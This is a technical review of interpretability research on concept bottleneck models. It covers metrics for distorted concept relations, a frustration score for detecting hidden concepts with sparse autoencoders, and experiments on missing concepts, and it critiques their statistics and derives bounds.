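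The parameter α sets how the hidden concepts relate to the known ones. Each hidden concept is attached to one pair of known concepts. Suppose "long beak" and "long legs" have a covariance of 0.5. At α = −1, the hidden concept has a covariance of 0.5 with both, which reinforces their relation. At α = 0, it is independent of both. At α = +1, it has a covariance of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other, which opposes their relation and creates concept frustration. The true covariances among the known concepts are the same in all three settings, so β always has the same target.

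The researchers trained CBMs jointly on 600 matched datasets, 200 for each value of α. The averages were as follows.

| Hidden concepts | Concept error (mean squared) | β |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (α = 0) | 2.1 | 26 |
| Reinforcing (α = −1) | 40.9 | 258 |
| Opposing (α = +1) | 63.7 | 373 |

Both measures were significantly higher at α = +1 than in the other two settings. The researchers concluded that frustration distorts the learned relations. But β also rose roughly tenfold when the hidden concepts reinforced the known relations. Much of the distortion therefore seems to come from hidden concepts being related to the known ones at all, and opposition makes it worse. A minority of extreme datasets also inflates the averages. The typical increase in β from the reinforcing to the opposing setting was about 40, while the averages differed by 115.

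The values of β are implausibly large for the published formula. The strength of the task signal in these datasets implies that the known concepts had variances of at least 10, so a squared error of 2.1 is modest and could not produce a β anywhere near 26. Even a model with constant scores would have a β of only 1. The reported figures most likely omit the division by ‖Cov(true)‖. That would not change which setting is worse, because the divisor is the same for all three matched datasets, but it would mean that these figures are not comparable with a β from another study.

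The reinforcing and opposing settings also differ in how much variance the generator adds to the hidden concepts to keep the full covariance matrix mathematically valid. It tends to add more when they oppose. For a single pair of known concepts with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, it adds 0.33 to a reinforcing hidden concept and 1.0 to an opposing one. Stronger hidden signals could make the known concepts harder to learn even without any contradiction. In principle, 64 numbers with little noise are enough to recover all 50 concepts almost exactly, so the errors must arise in training. Training the encoder on the concept labels alone would show how much of the distortion comes from also training it on the task.

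### What β misses

β compares two summaries of the data and never checks a score against its own label. With only two concepts of equal variance, a model could swap them completely and β would be zero, because the covariance of A with B is also the covariance of B with A. A third concept usually exposes the swap. If it has a covariance of 0.4 with the first concept and 0 with the second, swapping those two raises β from 0 to 0.41. Inverting every concept, so that "near" means "far" throughout, leaves β at zero however many concepts there are. So does shuffling the complete sets of scores among the images, after which the scores reveal nothing about the image to which they are attached.

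Concept accuracy would reveal all of these failures at once in a model trained on concept labels. They matter more when labels are scarce or absent, because nothing then determines which learned concept corresponds to which name. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives the example of a learned concept that represents "blue" in the position where the true list has "red". To correct for this, the paper pairs learned and true concepts by their correlations before computing any accuracy. β needs the same step, or it may be computed on the wrong pairs.

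A harder case is a model that has memorised which concepts occur together. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic images of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A CBM shown that bird predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested six newer and older concept models on these images. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. On ordinary photographs, a model that identified the species and then listed its usual attributes would reproduce the relations among concepts almost perfectly. Its β would be close to zero because it applied those relations too rigidly.

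β can also be high when the relations are intact. Suppose a cautious model pulls every score about 11% closer to its average. Every variance and covariance then shrinks by 20%, and β is 0.2, although the concepts relate to one another exactly as before. The problem is far worse for logits. If a logit CBM gives −5 to every absent concept and +5 to every present one, its covariances are 100 times those of the 0-or-1 labels, and β is 99 for a model that makes no mistakes.

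Comparing correlation matrices removes this fault. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two quantities' standard deviations (the square roots of their variances), so it does not depend on their scale. In the cautious model, the covariance of −0.5 becomes −0.4 and both variances become 0.8, so the correlation is −0.4 / 0.8 = −0.5, which is the true value. The table applies both versions to the two-concept example.

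| What the model does | Learned correlation | β | β from correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the relation | +0.10 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Swaps the concepts, or inverts both | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverts one concept | +0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Shrinks every covariance by 20% | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Adds independent errors | −0.42 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Adds the same error to both | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The version of β based on correlations also distinguishes shared from independent errors more clearly. In the last two rows, the ordinary β is only 1.4 times as high for the shared error as for the independent ones, but the version based on correlations is three times as high. In the experiment with hidden concepts, concept error and β rose together, so part of the rise in β may just reflect the rise in error. Comparing correlations would have helped to separate the two.

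Correlations can mislead too. Suppose that blurred images make the model independently uncertain about each concept, and that both scores become appropriately less extreme. The variances can then fall to 0.8 while the covariance stays at −0.5, which gives a correlation of −0.63. The relation looks stronger than it is because the scores omit the model's uncertainty. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a model that represents this uncertainty explicitly by learning a covariance matrix for the concepts, which researchers can inspect directly. The matrix can vary by input, or a single matrix can cover the whole dataset, which is easier to read but assumes that the dependencies are the same for every input.

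### Measuring relations by nearest neighbours

Two years before β, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, proposed four measures for models that represent concepts as vectors. For each measure, the researchers list every concept's nearest neighbours, usually three, in two sets of vectors and compute the share that the two lists have in common. Stability is the average overlap between two training runs of the same model that differ only in their random starting point. Robustness is the overlap after slight changes to the images and labels. Responsiveness is the share of neighbours that change when random noise replaces the data. Faithfulness compares the neighbours with those found by grouping concepts according to their effect on the task prediction.

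For comparison, they built vectors from the labels, with one entry for each training image showing whether the concept is present, so concepts that often occur together have similar vectors. On the bird photographs, these label vectors had a stability of 1.00 and a faithfulness of 0.73. The vectors of a CEM, averaged over all images that contain the concept, had a stability of 0.03 and a faithfulness of 0.06. With 112 concepts and three neighbours each, chance would give an overlap of about 0.03, so the neighbour lists from two training runs of the same CEM overlapped no more than random lists would. In a much easier test, each handwritten digit always appeared in its own colour, so the nearest neighbour of "2" should have been the colour of the 2s. The nearest neighbour was correct for 87% of concepts with the CEM's vectors and for all concepts with the label vectors.

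These results are weaker evidence against CEMs than they seem. A CEM computes each concept's vector with separate weights, and its label head can use each vector differently. Training therefore does little to make the vectors for "black wing" and "black tail" similar, even if the model correctly predicts that they occur together. Applying β to the predicted probabilities avoids this problem. Responsiveness is also weak evidence on its own, because vectors whose neighbours change at random between runs will change when noise replaces the data as well. Consistent with this, the CEM scored 0.98 on the birds.

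Raman and colleagues also tested whether relations between concepts help when an expert corrects a model. After the expert corrects some concepts, their algorithm fills in the others from the most similar corrected ones. On birds, similarities from the labels improved task accuracy when the expert had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. Similarities from the CEM's vectors reduced accuracy, and the worst learned vectors reduced it by up to 10%. Wrong relations can therefore do practical harm when a system relies on them. The experiment doesn't show that a model with a lower β responds better to corrections, because the relations that helped came from the labels, not from a model.

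β and the neighbour measures detect different failures. Shrinking all the scores equally does not change which concepts are closest, so the neighbour measures ignore the caution that raises β. They can also compare training runs without any true covariance matrix. But they discard the sign and strength of each relation. With only two concepts, each is always the other's nearest neighbour, so no neighbour measure could detect that "near the North Pole" had begun to rise with "near the South Pole".

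The oracle impurity score (OIS) has a similar limitation. Its helper networks can learn to use a concept's score in either direction, so inverting one of two concepts leaves the OIS at zero while β rises to 0.89. Raman and colleagues found that more robust vectors had a better OIS on most of their datasets, but they compared only CEM vectors and label vectors.

Much of the standard testing still doesn't measure relations between concepts. In the suite Alshami and colleagues published in November 2026, the measures for models with labelled concepts cover leakage, purity, the location and consistency of the visual evidence, and how few concepts a prediction needs. None of them compares the relations among learned concepts with those among true ones. The purity score also penalises some correct relations. For each true concept, it subtracts the agreement of the second-best matching prediction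 from that of the best, even when two concepts really do occur together. On the coloured digits, where "2" and its colour always appear together, a model that predicted every concept perfectly would have a purity of zero.

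## Can a hidden concept be detected from the contradictions it causes?

A high β shows that the relations among known concepts have changed, but not what caused the change. To look for a cause, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues also proposed searching a network's activations for an unnamed direction whose relations to two known concepts contradict the relation between those two concepts. They call this contradiction concept frustration, borrowing "frustration" from the physics of magnets, where three neighbouring atoms cannot all point in opposite directions to one another.

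Their main illustration is a search for buried treasure that uses the distances to the North and South Poles. On a globe of radius 1, the two distances along the ground always add up to about 3.14, so one can shrink only if the other grows. Halfway to the centre, the distances are measured along a sphere half the size and add up to only 1.57, which breaks the surface rule. On a flat Earth, digging straight down would change neither distance, so there would be no contradiction.

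### From three similarities to one score

The method treats each known concept and each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature as a direction in activation space. It requires a similarity measure for these directions, ranging from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same).

Take two known concepts with similarity s₁₂ and an unnamed direction u with similarities s₁ᵤ and s₂ᵤ to them. The triplet is frustrated when the product of all three similarities is negative. This happens when u resembles two concepts that oppose each other, or when u resembles one of two similar concepts and opposes the other. The strength of the contradiction is

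triplet frustration = max(0, −sign(s₁₂) × s₁ᵤ × s₂ᵤ).

Suppose the two known concepts have a similarity of −0.2 to each other, and an SAE direction u has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to them. The direction's similarity to both suggests, with a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, that the concepts are similar to each other. Their actual similarity is negative, so the triplet frustration is 0.30. If their similarities to u were −0.6 and 0.5, the product would also be negative, and the frustration would be zero.

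The pairwise frustration of two known concepts is the largest triplet frustration that any direction in the SAE's dictionary produces for that pair. If no other direction contradicts the example pair more strongly, its pairwise frustration is 0.30. Global frustration (γ) is the average pairwise frustration over all pairs of known concepts. Ten known concepts form 45 pairs, so if only the example pair is frustrated, γ is about 0.007. Finding a particular hidden concept therefore also requires the pairwise values.

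The formula uses the sign of s₁₂ but not its size. If the known similarity were −0.01 instead of −0.2, the same direction would still contribute 0.30, and at +0.01 it would contribute nothing. For nearly unrelated concepts, a small change between training runs can determine whether a direction counts as a contradiction.

### Measuring similarity by effect on the task

The obvious measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compared the directions of CBMs and SAEs in this Euclidean geometry. But cosine similarity treats every activation as equally important, and its value can depend on arbitrary choices of scale. Doubling one activation and halving every weight applied to it leaves the network's predictions the same but changes the cosines. Steck, Ekanadham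 and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, derived cases in which this kind of rescaling makes the similarities of learned representations meaningless. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* also finds little reason to expect that a network's representations have a flat geometry.

In experiments from *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), moving a representation in a straight line towards a target concept also changed probabilities that should have stayed the same.

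Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues instead compare directions by their effect on the task. They train a separate black-box classifier, a small neural network with one hidden layer, to predict the task label from the activations. For each input they compute its gradient g, which lists how fast the log-odds of "yes" change as each activation increases. If the classifier gives "yes" a probability p, the Fisher information matrix for that input is

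F = p(1 − p) × g gᵀ,

where g gᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in g. The matrix describes how much the predicted probabilities change when the activations move slightly. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so undecided cases count most. The researchers then average the matrices over inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8, which they treat as the region near the decision boundary. With F̄ for the average, the task-aligned similarity of directions u and v is

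uᵀF̄v / √(uᵀF̄u × vᵀF̄v).

Two directions are similar in this sense if moving along either one tends to change the prediction in the same way for the same inputs. Suppose there are two activations, and u increases the first by 1 while v increases the second by 1. The cosine similarity of u and v is 0. If g is (2, 1) for half of the inputs and (1, 2) for the rest, with equal p(1 − p), the average product of the two effects is 2 and the average square of each is 2.5, so the task-aligned similarity is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. If both directions also increase a third activation by 5, and the classifier ignores that activation, the cosine similarity rises to 0.96 but the task-aligned similarity stays at 0.8.

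Independent evidence indicates that matrices of this kind reflect what a network has learned. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) examined the average of g gᵀ without the weighting by p(1 − p). In networks trained on several tasks, including detecting smiles and neckties, this average had a correlation above 0.97 with a matrix built from the first layer's weights.

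A drawback of task-aligned similarity is that it depends on the task. A hidden concept that doesn't affect the prediction can't be detected, and the same pair can be frustrated for one task and not for another. Task-aligned similarity can also differ from the relation people have in mind. For example, two symptoms that never occur together may both raise the predicted risk of a disease. The symptoms are negatively correlated across patients, but their task-aligned similarity is positive.

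### Two limits on the score

Two limits follow from these definitions by algebra. They are deductions, not findings of Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues.

If the black-box classifier is linear, frustration is always zero. A linear classifier has the same gradient w everywhere, so F̄ is a multiple of the rank-one matrix w wᵀ. The similarity of any two directions is then +1 if they push the prediction the same way and −1 if they push it in opposite ways. When two concepts push in opposite ways, any third direction must match one and oppose the other, so no contradiction is possible. The same is true of a non-linear classifier whose prediction depends on only one weighted sum of the activations, because its gradients all lie along the same line.

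A neural network may still face this limit. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn a linear function. They proved that training from small enough initial weights turns every hidden unit almost exactly towards or away from that function's direction. The gradients of such a network lie almost along one line, so F̄ would be nearly rank one. The proof assumes a numerical target, normally distributed inputs and a simpler training procedure than the one in the frustration experiments, so it only suggests what may happen there.

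The other limit is a ceiling:

pairwise frustration ≤ (1 − |s₁₂|) / 2.

To see why, treat similarities as cosines of angles, which is valid in the task-aligned geometry too. Let the known concepts oppose each other, with an angle θ between them, and let u make angles a and b with them. The product of the two cosines is

cos a × cos b = [cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)] / 2.

The angle a + b, measured through u, is at least θ, so the first term in the brackets is at most cos θ, which equals −|s₁₂|. The second term is at most 1. Together, these bounds give the ceiling. If the known concepts are similar instead, reversing one of them leads to the same result.

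Pairwise frustration can therefore never exceed 0.5. The ceiling is 0.40 for the example pair, 0.10 for a pair with a similarity of 0.8 or −0.8, and 0.025 at 0.95. In the flat-Earth story, the contradiction is most striking when someone believes that the two distances are perfect opposites, but a model that represented them that way would have a frustration of exactly zero. A fall in the score can mean that a contradiction has gone, or only that the two known concepts have become more closely related.

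### Round worlds and flat worlds

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues simulated both worlds 50 times, with 8,000 locations each. They mixed the two distances and the depth into 64 activations with a little noise. Each SAE had 60 features. The CBM received labels for the distances but not for depth. The task was to predict whether a location lay within 0.75 of a fixed point on the equator.

| Average over 50 simulations | Flat world | Round world | p-value |
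|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned γ | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.0059 |
| Euclidean γ | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.118 |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.284 |
| Black-box accuracy | 0.876 | 0.894 | < 0.0001 |

The task-aligned score differed between the two worlds on average, but the Euclidean score and concept error did not differ significantly. The task-aligned score therefore detected a difference that a check against the labels would have missed. Individual simulations varied widely, though. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the round world in a random pair would have the higher task-aligned score only about two times in three.

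The researchers tried five probability ranges for averaging the Fisher matrix and kept the one with the strongest effect, 0.2 to 0.8. Choosing the range this way makes the p-value somewhat too low, but multiplying it by five to correct for the choice still gives about 0.03. They report similar results for the other ranges.

A more serious problem is that the classifiers did no better than always answering "no". The distances and the depth do not determine longitude, so a location near the treasure has the same activations, apart from noise, as locations on the far side of the world. The published sampling rules put about 12% of flat-world locations and 11% of round-world locations within range of the treasure. Always answering "no" would therefore be right 88% and 89% of the time, almost exactly the classifiers' accuracy.

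The classifiers' probabilities could still carry useful information, but the averaging step no longer works as described. In the round world, the chance of treasure given the two distances and the depth never exceeds 27%, so a well-calibrated classifier would have no decision boundary there, and the range from 0.2 to 0.8 would select only inputs with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.27. In the flat world, the chance is either zero or one half. The two Fisher matrices therefore describe very different parts of the classifiers' range, and this alone could produce a difference in γ.

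The known concepts also relate differently in the two worlds. In the flat world, the sampling rules imply a correlation of about −0.88 between the true distances. In the round world, the distances are perfectly negatively correlated at any single depth, but their correlation across all depths is about +0.14 because both shrink with depth. Each distance has a correlation of about −0.75 with depth. These three correlations are consistent with one another, and the contradiction arises only when a rule that holds at a fixed depth is applied to the whole globe. If the model's similarities follow the correlations even loosely, the maximum possible score is lower in the flat world, so its score could be lower for that reason alone.

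### Results on 600 synthetic datasets

A broader test used the same 600 datasets as the β experiment, with the averaging range already fixed. The black-box classifiers were about 94% accurate whether the hidden concepts were independent, reinforcing or opposing.

| Hidden concepts | Task-aligned γ | Euclidean γ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0160 | 0.0076 |
| Reinforcing | 0.0276 | 0.0074 |
| Opposing | 0.0367 | 0.0080 |

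The task-aligned score was significantly higher when the hidden concepts opposed the known relations than when they reinforced them or were independent of them (p < 0.0001). The Euclidean score was also higher with opposing than with reinforcing concepts (p = 0.011), but typically by only about 2%. Within matched datasets, the Euclidean score was usually lower with opposing concepts than with independent ones, so it would be a poor detector.

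But, as with β, more than half of the rise appeared when the hidden concepts reinforced the known relations and should have caused no frustration. In some datasets, the known concepts could predict at least part of the hidden concepts' influence on the task. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues also grouped these datasets by whether the predictable part added to the known concepts' own influence or worked against it. The score was higher in both groups than in datasets without this overlap. The score seems to respond to hidden concepts that are related to the known ones in any way, and somewhat more strongly to those that contradict them.

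The rank-one limit makes even this result puzzling. Because the labels and activations in these datasets both come from weighted sums of the concepts, the ideal classifier depends on only one weighted sum of the activations, and γ would be zero in all three settings. The scores must come from the trained classifiers falling short of that ideal, which would explain why the scores are so low. A better classifier could therefore make the signal disappear. The differences between settings may partly reflect distortion in the CBM's own directions, since its concept errors followed the same order.

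No single value of γ indicates a hidden concept. Flat worlds, which were meant to contain no contradiction, averaged 0.126, more than three times the average for datasets built to be frustrated. The score is informative only when compared with a matched case, which someone with a single trained model rarely has. If they suspect a particular concept, they can compare models with and without it, as the researchers did for sarcastic headlines and for photographs of gulls and terns.

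### Dependence on the dictionary and its worst direction

Because pairwise frustration is a maximum over the SAE's directions, adding directions can raise it but never lower it. Even random directions can produce a positive score. Suppose two known concepts are unrelated and the task-aligned geometry has 100 equally important dimensions. The most frustrating of 300 random directions would score about 0.04, and the most frustrating of 3,000 about 0.06. With only two important dimensions, 60 evenly spread directions would bring the score within 0.001 of its ceiling, so it would measure only how closely the known concepts are related. Scores from dictionaries of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Every dictionary in the flat-Earth experiment had 60 features, so size cannot explain the difference between those worlds.

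A random dictionary of the same size would show how much of a score is due to chance. Rocchi and colleagues showed why this control matters using a different measure, coverage, which is the share of the CBM's directions that positive combinations of SAE directions can rebuild. Random dictionaries had higher coverage than trained ones in all six comparisons, so without the control, high coverage would have looked like a success. For ImageNet photographs and the vision network DINOv2, coverage was 0.87 with a random dictionary and 0.01 with a trained one.

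The dictionary may also lack a direction for the hidden concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. A rare hidden concept could therefore cause contradictions without raising the score, so a low score is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

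Even when the search finds a strongly frustrating direction, another training run may not contain it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that large SAEs that differed only in their random starting points shared about 30% of their features. SAEs with the kind of sparsity penalty used in the frustration experiments were more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but some reappeared in almost none. As a group, the unstable features still occupied much the same region of the activation space in each run, but the SAEs divided that region differently.

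Choosing the single worst direction is risky when dictionaries vary like this, because that direction may be a feature that exists in only one run. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues acknowledge that other choices could be informative. Two simple safeguards would be retraining the SAE several times and keeping only the contradictions that recur, or measuring frustration against whole groups of related directions.

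The worst direction also does not necessarily represent a new concept, because any direction halfway between two opposed concepts reaches the ceiling. For the example pair, with a similarity of −0.2, the sum of the two known directions has a similarity of 0.63 to each, which gives a frustration of 0.40. An SAE feature that responds to either concept could therefore look like the strongest possible evidence of a hidden one. Depth in the round world is also a combination of known concepts. The two distances add up to 3.14 × (1 − depth), so anyone who knows both can work out the depth. Naming depth may still change how a person thinks about the distances, but it adds no information.

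*Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The search for frustration suits discovery too, if its result is treated as a candidate for inspection. A person can look at the inputs that activate the direction most strongly, and can subtract the part that the known concepts explain to see whether anything remains to be named.

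## How do known concepts change when a hidden one is left out, added or suppressed?

Finding a candidate for a hidden concept doesn't show how much that concept matters. A model that lacks the concept may lose accuracy, store the missing information under another concept's name, or weight the known concepts differently. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss of accuracy on the synthetic data they used to test β and frustration.

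### The best accuracy without the hidden concept

In those datasets, the label depends on the sign of a task score, a noisy weighted sum of all the concepts. Someone who knows the true values of the known concepts can predict part of that score. The remainder is independent of everything they know. If P is the variance of the predictable part and R is the variance of the remainder, the best possible accuracy is

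accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(P / R).

When P and R are equal, this gives 75%. The remainder has the opposite sign to the predictable part half the time and is larger in magnitude in half of those cases, so it overturns the prediction a quarter of the time.

Four terms determine P and R:

P = T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃ and R = T₄ + noise variance.

T₁ is the variance that the known concepts contribute through their own weights. T₃ is the variance of the part of the hidden concepts' contribution that the known concepts can predict. T₂ is positive if these two contributions tend to push the score the same way and negative if they tend to cancel. T₄ is the variance of the part of the hidden concepts' contribution that the known concepts can't predict.

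The smallest case has one known and one hidden concept, both with a weight of 1 in the task score. Let the known concept's variance and T₄ both be 1, with no noise. If the two concepts have a covariance of b, then T₁ = 1, T₂ = b and T₃ = b², so P = (1 + b)².

| Covariance b | P | Best weight for the known concept | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 81% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 65% |

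The known concept has the same effect on the task in all three rows, but its best weight changes because it also helps predict the hidden one. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. At a covariance of −1, the best weight is zero, so the label head would ignore a concept that matters. At −1.5, it is −0.5, and the head would count the concept as evidence against the label it supports. A label head can therefore misrepresent a concept's effect even when the encoder is perfect and the concept scores contain no leakage or errors.

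The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. If the hidden concept had a weight of −1 instead of 1, the 81% and the 65% would swap, even though the two concepts would be related in the same way.

The experiments by Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues don't support their conclusion that frustration harms accuracy mainly through T₂. Their CBMs were 78.3% accurate when the hidden concepts were independent of the known ones, 71.8% when they reinforced the known relations and 69.9% when they opposed them. But T₂ averaged close to zero in every setting and did not differ significantly between reinforcing and opposing concepts (p = 0.74). T₃ was typically about 640 higher with reinforcing concepts than with independent ones, and about 2,060 higher with opposing ones, while T₁ averaged only 251. Since T₄ stayed the same, the formula implies that the best possible accuracy was usually highest with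 opposing concepts, where the trained models did worst.

The fall in accuracy therefore seems to come from training rather than from a limit on the information the known concepts contain about the hidden one. A likely reason is that T₃ becomes this large only when some known concepts nearly duplicate one another. Recovering the hidden signal then means subtracting almost identical scores, and small errors in those scores would swamp the difference.

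### Leaving concepts out of the training set

The formula describes a classifier that receives true concept values. A jointly trained CBM can do better by putting the missing information into its concept scores. Parisini and colleagues tested this in their leakage paper by deleting concepts from five datasets. They first measured how well a label head could predict labels from the true values of the remaining concepts.

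| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all true concepts | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.749 |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| Birds (CUB) | 22 of 112 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 10 of 18 | 0.999 | 0.840 |

The TabularToy figure follows from the label rule, which is "yes" when at least two of the three concepts are present. If the two remaining concepts agree, which happens about 58% of the time, they determine the label. If they disagree, the label depends on the deleted concept, and the head's prediction is no better than chance. Expected accuracy is therefore 58% plus half of 42%, or 79%. The bird figure shows how much the attributes overlap, since a fifth of them are enough to identify the species five times out of six.

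Parisini and colleagues then trained soft CBMs on the full and reduced sets, with low, intermediate and high weight on the concept labels. They counted a model as leaking more if concepts-task or interconcept leakage was clearly higher and the other score was not clearly lower. By this rule, the reduced sets produced more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. With a low weight, task accuracy stayed about the same as with the full set, so accuracy alone would not show that concepts were missing. With a high weight, task accuracy fell. The researchers warn that even stronger supervision is generally not enough to prevent the leakage.

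Before any training of this kind, they recommend fitting several label heads to the true concepts, from simple to complex. If even the complex heads do badly, the concept set is incomplete. Trying only a simple head could mislead, because a head that is too simple will also do badly when the concept set is complete. On a non-linear version of TabularToy, a linear head with all three true concepts reached only 0.687, a bigger drop than deleting a concept caused in the original task.

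The task accuracy of concept embedding models (CEMs) gives almost no sign that concepts are missing. On the bird photographs, it is essentially the same with up to 90% of the concepts removed. Parisini and colleagues found that a CEM's task accuracy tracks how much its concept vectors reveal about the task label, but doesn't track its concept accuracy. Giving the concept labels more weight in training makes each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the others.

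### A benchmark where the missing concept is known

With real photographs, researchers can rarely tell which concept is missing or where a model has encoded it. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using pictures of fictional robots that belong to one of two types, according to a rule the researchers wrote. One concept in the rule is whether the feet are pointy or flat. There are ten foot designs, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures include only six.

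The researchers compared a full set of seven concepts, including "pointy feet", with a set of twelve that imitates what people might list after looking at the training pictures. The second set has a separate concept for each of the six foot designs in those pictures. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots have one of four new foot designs. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly labelled "absent", and no concept in the second set shows whether the feet are pointy.

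The table gives task accuracy before and after someone corrects all the concepts of the robots whose predictions seem likely to change. An ordinary neural network without concepts reached 88%.

| Model | Full set, before | Full set, corrected | Foot shape missing, before | Foot shape missing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
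| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

With the full set, every corrected model did better than the ordinary network. With foot shape missing, none did.

The CBM in this benchmark has a head trained on true concept labels, separately from the encoder, so training on the task can't change its concepts. Leaving out a concept only lowers its accuracy. After correction, the CBM missing a concept was right for 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with new ones. With the full set of concepts, the figures were 93% and 91%.

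The CEM does store the missing concept. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the vectors for the six foot concepts to tell pointy feet from flat ones. A probe trained on robots with new designs was at least 99% accurate on other robots with new designs. The vectors therefore contained the foot shape of designs that the CEM had never seen in training, even though all six concepts were absent from those robots. But a probe trained on familiar designs and tested on new ones was between 30% and 90% accurate across four training runs. The vectors usually stored the foot shape of new designs in a form that a label head trained on familiar feet couldn't use.

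The run that reached 90% was an exception. Its label head responded to the shape of new feet about two thirds as strongly as to the shape of familiar ones, and it classified 83% of robots with new feet correctly, compared with 71% to 74% in the other runs. So whether a CEM makes up for a missing concept can depend on its random starting point. The CEM's average accuracy was also close to the ordinary network's, and it reached 88.1% after up to three corrections per robot. The CEM therefore predicted labels well, but a person who confirmed all six foot concepts as absent would not know that their vectors still described the feet.

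Correcting concepts can lower the accuracy of ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution. A correction replaces the representation computed from the image with a standard one for "present" or "absent". Training fits these two standard representations to the model's own detector, so they end up nearly identical if the detector can't recognise the concept. The correction then discards information drawn from the image and adds almost none. Correcting up to three concepts per robot lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 83.3%, and correcting all of them only restored it to its starting level.

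In ECBM, the energy-based variant, learning an incomplete set of concepts makes the image encoding worse for the task, even before anyone corrects anything. ECBM uses the same encoding to detect concepts and to predict the label. When the researchers retrained it without the concept part of its loss, accuracy rose in all four runs, by about 8 percentage points on average. The missing foot shape may not be the only cause, because accuracy also rose for robots with familiar feet, and the incomplete set divides one simple concept into six rarer ones.

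### Adding the missing concept

If leaving out a concept distorts the known ones, adding it should reduce the distortion. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues tested this on real data with two tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and the intensity of sentiment as the hidden one. Another language model scored the headlines on all three. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both rise with intensity.

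The other task was to distinguish gulls from terns in 887 photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, which tend to occur together. The hidden concept was a solid wing pattern, which is correlated positively with white upperparts and negatively with a gull-like shape.

For each task, the researchers trained one CBM on the two known concepts and another on all three, and compared both with the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They measured frustration only between the two known concepts. They repeated this using ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, called folds, and holds out a different one each time.

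| Task and measure | Two concepts | Three concepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm: task-aligned frustration | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0488 |
| Sarcasm: Euclidean frustration | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.49 |
| Sarcasm: task accuracy | 0.728 | 0.805 | 0.058 |
| Gull or tern: task-aligned frustration | 0.068 | 0.006 | 0.0488 |
| Gull or tern: Euclidean frustration | 0.0072 | 0.0070 | 0.56 |
| Gull or tern: task accuracy | 0.639 | 0.755 | 0.097 |

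Average task-aligned frustration fell by about 90% in both tasks, while the Euclidean score did not change significantly. The theory predicts this result, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-values come from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the ten differences by size and can therefore give only certain values. The largest possible value below 0.05 is 0.0488 and the next is 0.0645, so in each task a slight change in the ranking would have made the result non-significant.

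The test also assumes that the ten differences are independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples, so the p-values are probably too small. In the sarcasm task, a few folds seem to account for most of the fall, since the average difference was 0.039 but the typical one was only 0.003.

More seriously, the experiments don't show why frustration fell. The researchers chose each task's three concepts because their correlations were contradictory. They report no control, in the main results or the supplement, that adds a third concept useful for the task but consistent with the other two. Such a concept might also lower frustration, because any useful third concept reduces the pressure from the task loss to distort the other two, whether or not it contradicts them. The frustration score would also fall if the third concept merely made the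 two known ones more strongly related, because that lowers the score's maximum.

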